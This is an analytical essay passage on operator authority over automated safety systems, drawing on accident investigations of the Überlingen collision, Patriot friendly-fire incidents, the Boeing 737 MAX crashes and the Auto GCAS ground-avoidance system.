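When a hard stop blocks an order, a doctor can often wait for a pharmacist, but a pilot or a missile crew may have less than a minute to act. Investigators can reconstruct that time from flight recorders, radar data and interviews. Their reports show in unusual detail what operators knew, when they knew it and what they could still have done.

### Contradictory instructions over Überlingen

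On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on course to collide at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks other aircraft through their transponders. TCAS first alerts pilots to nearby traffic. If a collision becomes likely, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots carry out themselves.

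When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its crew received the advisory to descend. Sending the lower aircraft up would have made their paths cross. The table follows the chronology in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

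| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; crew begins to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 29 | controller repeats the instruction | crew is descending |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
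| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and an on-screen warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus and noticed the conflict late. TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, so he did not know about them.

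In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight twice pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The first time, the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Nobody mentioned that TCAS took priority. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A crew's safety therefore depends on what the other crew does. If each crew independently follows its advisory 90% of the time, both do so in only 81% of encounters. TCAS could reverse its advisories under certain conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, but these conditions never arose because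 both aircraft were descending.

The pilots formally had the final decision, since the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, at the time let them use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory but also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. The BFU objected that ICAO's wording gave pilots "freedom of decision which according to the TCAS philosophy must not be granted". It accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but argued that they had no better basis for a decision than TCAS did. Neither crew could have avoided the other aircraft by sight, because it was dark and the two were closing at more than 700 knots.

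The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the air traffic company's managers, who had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years.

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, in which a crew manoeuvred against an advisory after a controller's contrary instruction, as another crew later did at Überlingen. In a letter to governments after the Überlingen crash, ICAO (2002) noted that its 1997 training objectives already told pilots to follow the advisory in such a conflict. It added this rule to its operating procedures in 2003. The UK CAA's version, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and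 never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once they report the advisory, the controller must stop trying to change their flight path.

Pilots may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. A note in ICAO's procedure (2003) gives priority to warnings of a stall, wind shear or proximity to the ground. These exceptions cover most of what a pilot might know that isn't available to TCAS. Otherwise, the most important fact is what the other crew has been advised to do. The computers have coordinated that advice, but the pilot can't see it. In the QT case, by contrast, the doctor knew about an ECG that the software had not used.

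The rule deliberately limits operator authority. Pilots are physically able to refuse the advisory, but they break the rule if they do so without a safety reason. The rule doesn't guarantee compliance. In an incident that Swiss investigators reported in 2013, a crew followed its advisory at first but then obeyed a controller instead, and the two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

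### Patriot missiles in Iraq

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that detects and classifies incoming objects and fires missiles to intercept them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, explains its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6 on the scale of automation.

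The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile heading straight for them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft's identification system had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew, so it didn't answer Patriot's automatic query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

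The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The Ministry thinks the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. If they had a minute, they could have spent at least part of it waiting, but ten seconds would have left time for little more than accepting or rejecting the symbol on the screen.

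Their training discouraged waiting in any case. Both accounts describe a doctrine of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. Hawley also reports that earlier tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that operators' training never covered this. The crew had formal authority over the launch but lacked the information most likely to make them doubt the classification.

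After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. That precaution failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. This was a failure of operator authority because nobody had decided to attack.

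The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But the Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for a war in which the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

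Patriot's two mistaken attacks amounted to one per 20,500 of the 41,000 sorties flown, but they made up 18% of its 11 engagements. If real enemies are rare enough, a system can classify almost every friendly aircraft correctly and still be wrong nearly one time in five when it attacks. An operator who knows only that the system is almost always right would trust its warnings far too much.

The Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and better data sharing between air-defence systems. Hawley supports better training but doubts that operators can reliably supervise such a system. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated", and even well-trained people struggle to stay vigilant through long uneventful periods. In a later test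 of upgraded Patriot software, similar friendly-fire errors were still too frequent.

Hawley and the Board both accept that some attacks require automation. A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to authorise each shot. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley thinks this is often impractical against ballistic missiles because there is too little time. No more missiles arrived during the invasion, so the new rule went untested.

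### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike Patriot's crews, who knew their system could fire automatically, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 did not know that software could push down the nose of their Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘A Gap’*.

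The software, MCAS, could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight this sensor was faulty, and its readings made MCAS push the nose down unnecessarily. Indonesian investigators said the pilots had never been told how to respond quickly to such a malfunction (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

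MCAS lowered the aircraft's nose without first recommending this to the pilots or getting their approval, so it was not a decision-support system. The pilots could raise the nose again with switches on their control columns, but MCAS could then lower it again. To stop it, they had to cut the power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. They therefore had a way to refuse MCAS's action, but nobody had explained the system to them or told them that this was how to stop it. The catalogue summary for *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes MCAS as "undisclosed".

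Operator authority failed because MCAS took a consequential action that the pilots had not chosen, and explanation failed because the pilots lacked the information they needed to stop it. The pilots had little time, but the flight lasted much longer than the 36 seconds the crews had over Überlingen. A warning that named MCAS and the suspect sensor might have let the pilots use that time better.

Explanation alone might not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines how to respond to the fault. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power to the motor, but could not then move the stabiliser far enough by hand. They also faced a barrage of alarms, and Boeing had not sufficiently considered how these would affect pilots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019).

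Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). They also found problems with maintenance and training. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concentrated on how Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had judged the design to be safe. Both had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unintended activation, but the NTSB found that neither crew reacted as expected. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) urged the FAA to change how it assesses designs, including by considering how pilots respond to several alarms at once. Designers who rely on operators to correct a machine's errors should test whether real operators can do so.

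### When there is no time to decide

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the strongest case against responding to these accidents by prohibiting machines from ever taking a consequential action before a person decides. The US Air Force introduced it on F-16 fighters in 2014 and later on the F-35. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they become disoriented, concentrate too hard on a target or lose consciousness in a tight turn, and a warning can't help a pilot who is unconscious.

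Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point from which it can avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it at any time. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and Auto GCAS pulled his F-16 out of a dive while his instructor was telling him to recover. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

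The argument for acting automatically depends on time. Suppose a pilot needs r seconds to notice a danger and decide what to do, and the aircraft needs m seconds to pull up. She can save herself only if she notices the danger while the time to impact, T, satisfies

T > r + m.

If the machine waits until T is barely more than m, an alert pilot has already had a chance to decide, so it takes over only from someone who has not acted and can no longer do so in time. If it acted much earlier, it would override pilots who were deliberately flying low and still in control.

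Supporters of a strict rule can reply that Auto GCAS is a narrow exception. It responds to one danger, which practically no pilot wants to ignore, so it doesn't choose between competing aims. It acts very late and returns control immediately. Its developers ranked avoiding harm first, not interfering with the pilot's flying second and preventing collisions third. Few automatic systems meet these conditions. MCAS acted on a faulty reading while the pilots were conscious and trying to fly the aircraft, and it could act again after they corrected it.

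Auto GCAS still breaks the authority invariant, because the pilot did not make the decision to intervene. The Air Force arguably made it in advance, as Santoro recommends for military systems generally.

A shortage of time is not enough to justify automatic action, because the machine may be wrong. Let p be the probability that the danger is real when the system reacts, and s the probability that the operator would deal with a real danger anyway. If L is the harm from failing to respond to a real danger and H the harm from responding to a false one, automatic action reduces expected harm when

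p(1 − s)L > (1 − p)H.

For Auto GCAS, H is usually small because a needless pull-up interrupts a pilot's flying for only a few seconds, although it could be dangerous in close formation. For Patriot, a false alarm can kill a friendly crew. Nine of its 11 engagements in Iraq were against real missiles, so p was about 0.82. If operators could never have responded in time, s would be zero, and firing every time would reduce harm unless a mistaken shot was more than 4.5 times as harmful as a missed missile.

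This calculation compares only firing every time with never firing, so its apparent support for automatic fire does not rule out waiting. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have had a minute, and if they could have used it to check, waiting was the best choice. The calculation also treats p as fixed, although better identification equipment could have raised it. Automatic action is most defensible when the operator has no time to check, the machine is rarely wrong and its mistakes do little harm.

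Collision avoidance between airliners nearly meets these conditions. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly a TCAS advisory automatically unless the pilots take over. This would remove the hesitation seen in the Tupolev but make the accuracy of the advisory more important.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A crumple zone protects the people in the car, but here the operator is harmed, and the technology and the organisations behind it are protected. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

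An Army board recommended formally reprimanding a Patriot tactical director for failing to destroy a missile in flight after a launch the director had never meant to order. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and accuses the board of hindsight bias, since the evidence that the track was false was much easier to recognise afterwards. He also argues that both Patriot crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

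Investigations don't always blame the operators. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that nobody had been charged or disciplined. The NTSB's report on the 737 MAX examined the assumptions behind the design and did not analyse the pilots' actions. Under German law, the BFU investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, though it listed the Tupolev crew's descent as an immediate cause.

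Elish's idea also doesn't excuse every operator. A fair judgment depends on whether the operator had the relevant information, enough time and a workable way to act differently. The Lion Air pilots lacked the information. The Tupolev's crew could hear the advisory and could have climbed, but their manual gave them reasons to trust the controller. An operator who ignored clear rules and good information would have a weaker defence.

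The right to override a system can make operators more likely to be blamed unfairly. Green warns of this with caseworkers who use flawed risk scores. Investigators should therefore ask what the operator could realistically have done with the override, not just whether one existed.

### Accidents that never happen

Accident reports can't show how often operators prevent accidents, because successful interventions rarely lead to an investigation. Suppose one type of aircraft has 100 dangerous software faults in a year and its pilots correct 99 of them. Another type has one such fault, which its pilots fail to correct. Each type has one accident, so a reader of the two reports could easily conclude that both groups of pilots were equally poor at handling faults.

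The same problem distorts comparisons between people and machines. When Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft up, the Air Force can examine the flight data and count a life saved, but there is usually no record to count when a pilot notices the ground in time and pulls up herself. Near-miss reports help fill this gap, but they depend on someone recognising the danger and recording it properly.

The aircraft used for Lion Air Flight 610 had a similar problem on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. According to the KNKT report's summary, their record of the defect was incomplete and the fault remained. Most people know about the safe landing only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.
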